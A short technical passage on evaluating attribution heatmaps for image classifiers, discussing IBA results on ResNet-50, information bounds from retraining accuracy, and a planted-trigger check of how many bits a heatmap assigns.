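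In IBA's own results on ResNet-50, changing β from 1/k to 10/k cut the average score per feature by a factor of 2.5. But the removal score changed by at most 0.002, and the localisation score rose only from 0.606 to 0.620. If one of these settings gives the right number of bits, the other is badly wrong, and the tests don't show which one is right.

Retraining comes closest to measuring information, because accuracy and mutual information constrain each other. With two equally common classes, if the best possible classifier is right 90% of the time, the remaining pixels carry between 0.531 and 0.8 bits about the label. A real network may be less accurate than the best classifier, so its accuracy establishes only the lower bound. But this bound is on the information that a whole set of pixels carries about the true label, not the information that one pixel carries about the original network's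 output.

Planting a trigger in the images could provide a direct check on the number of bits a heatmap assigns. If the trigger appears at random in half of the images, and the network outputs one class whenever it is present and another whenever it is absent, the trigger carries exactly 1 bit about the output. A heatmap that ranks the trigger first passes a localisation test even if it assigns the trigger 1,000 bits, but comparing the heatmap's total with the known 1 bit would reveal the error.
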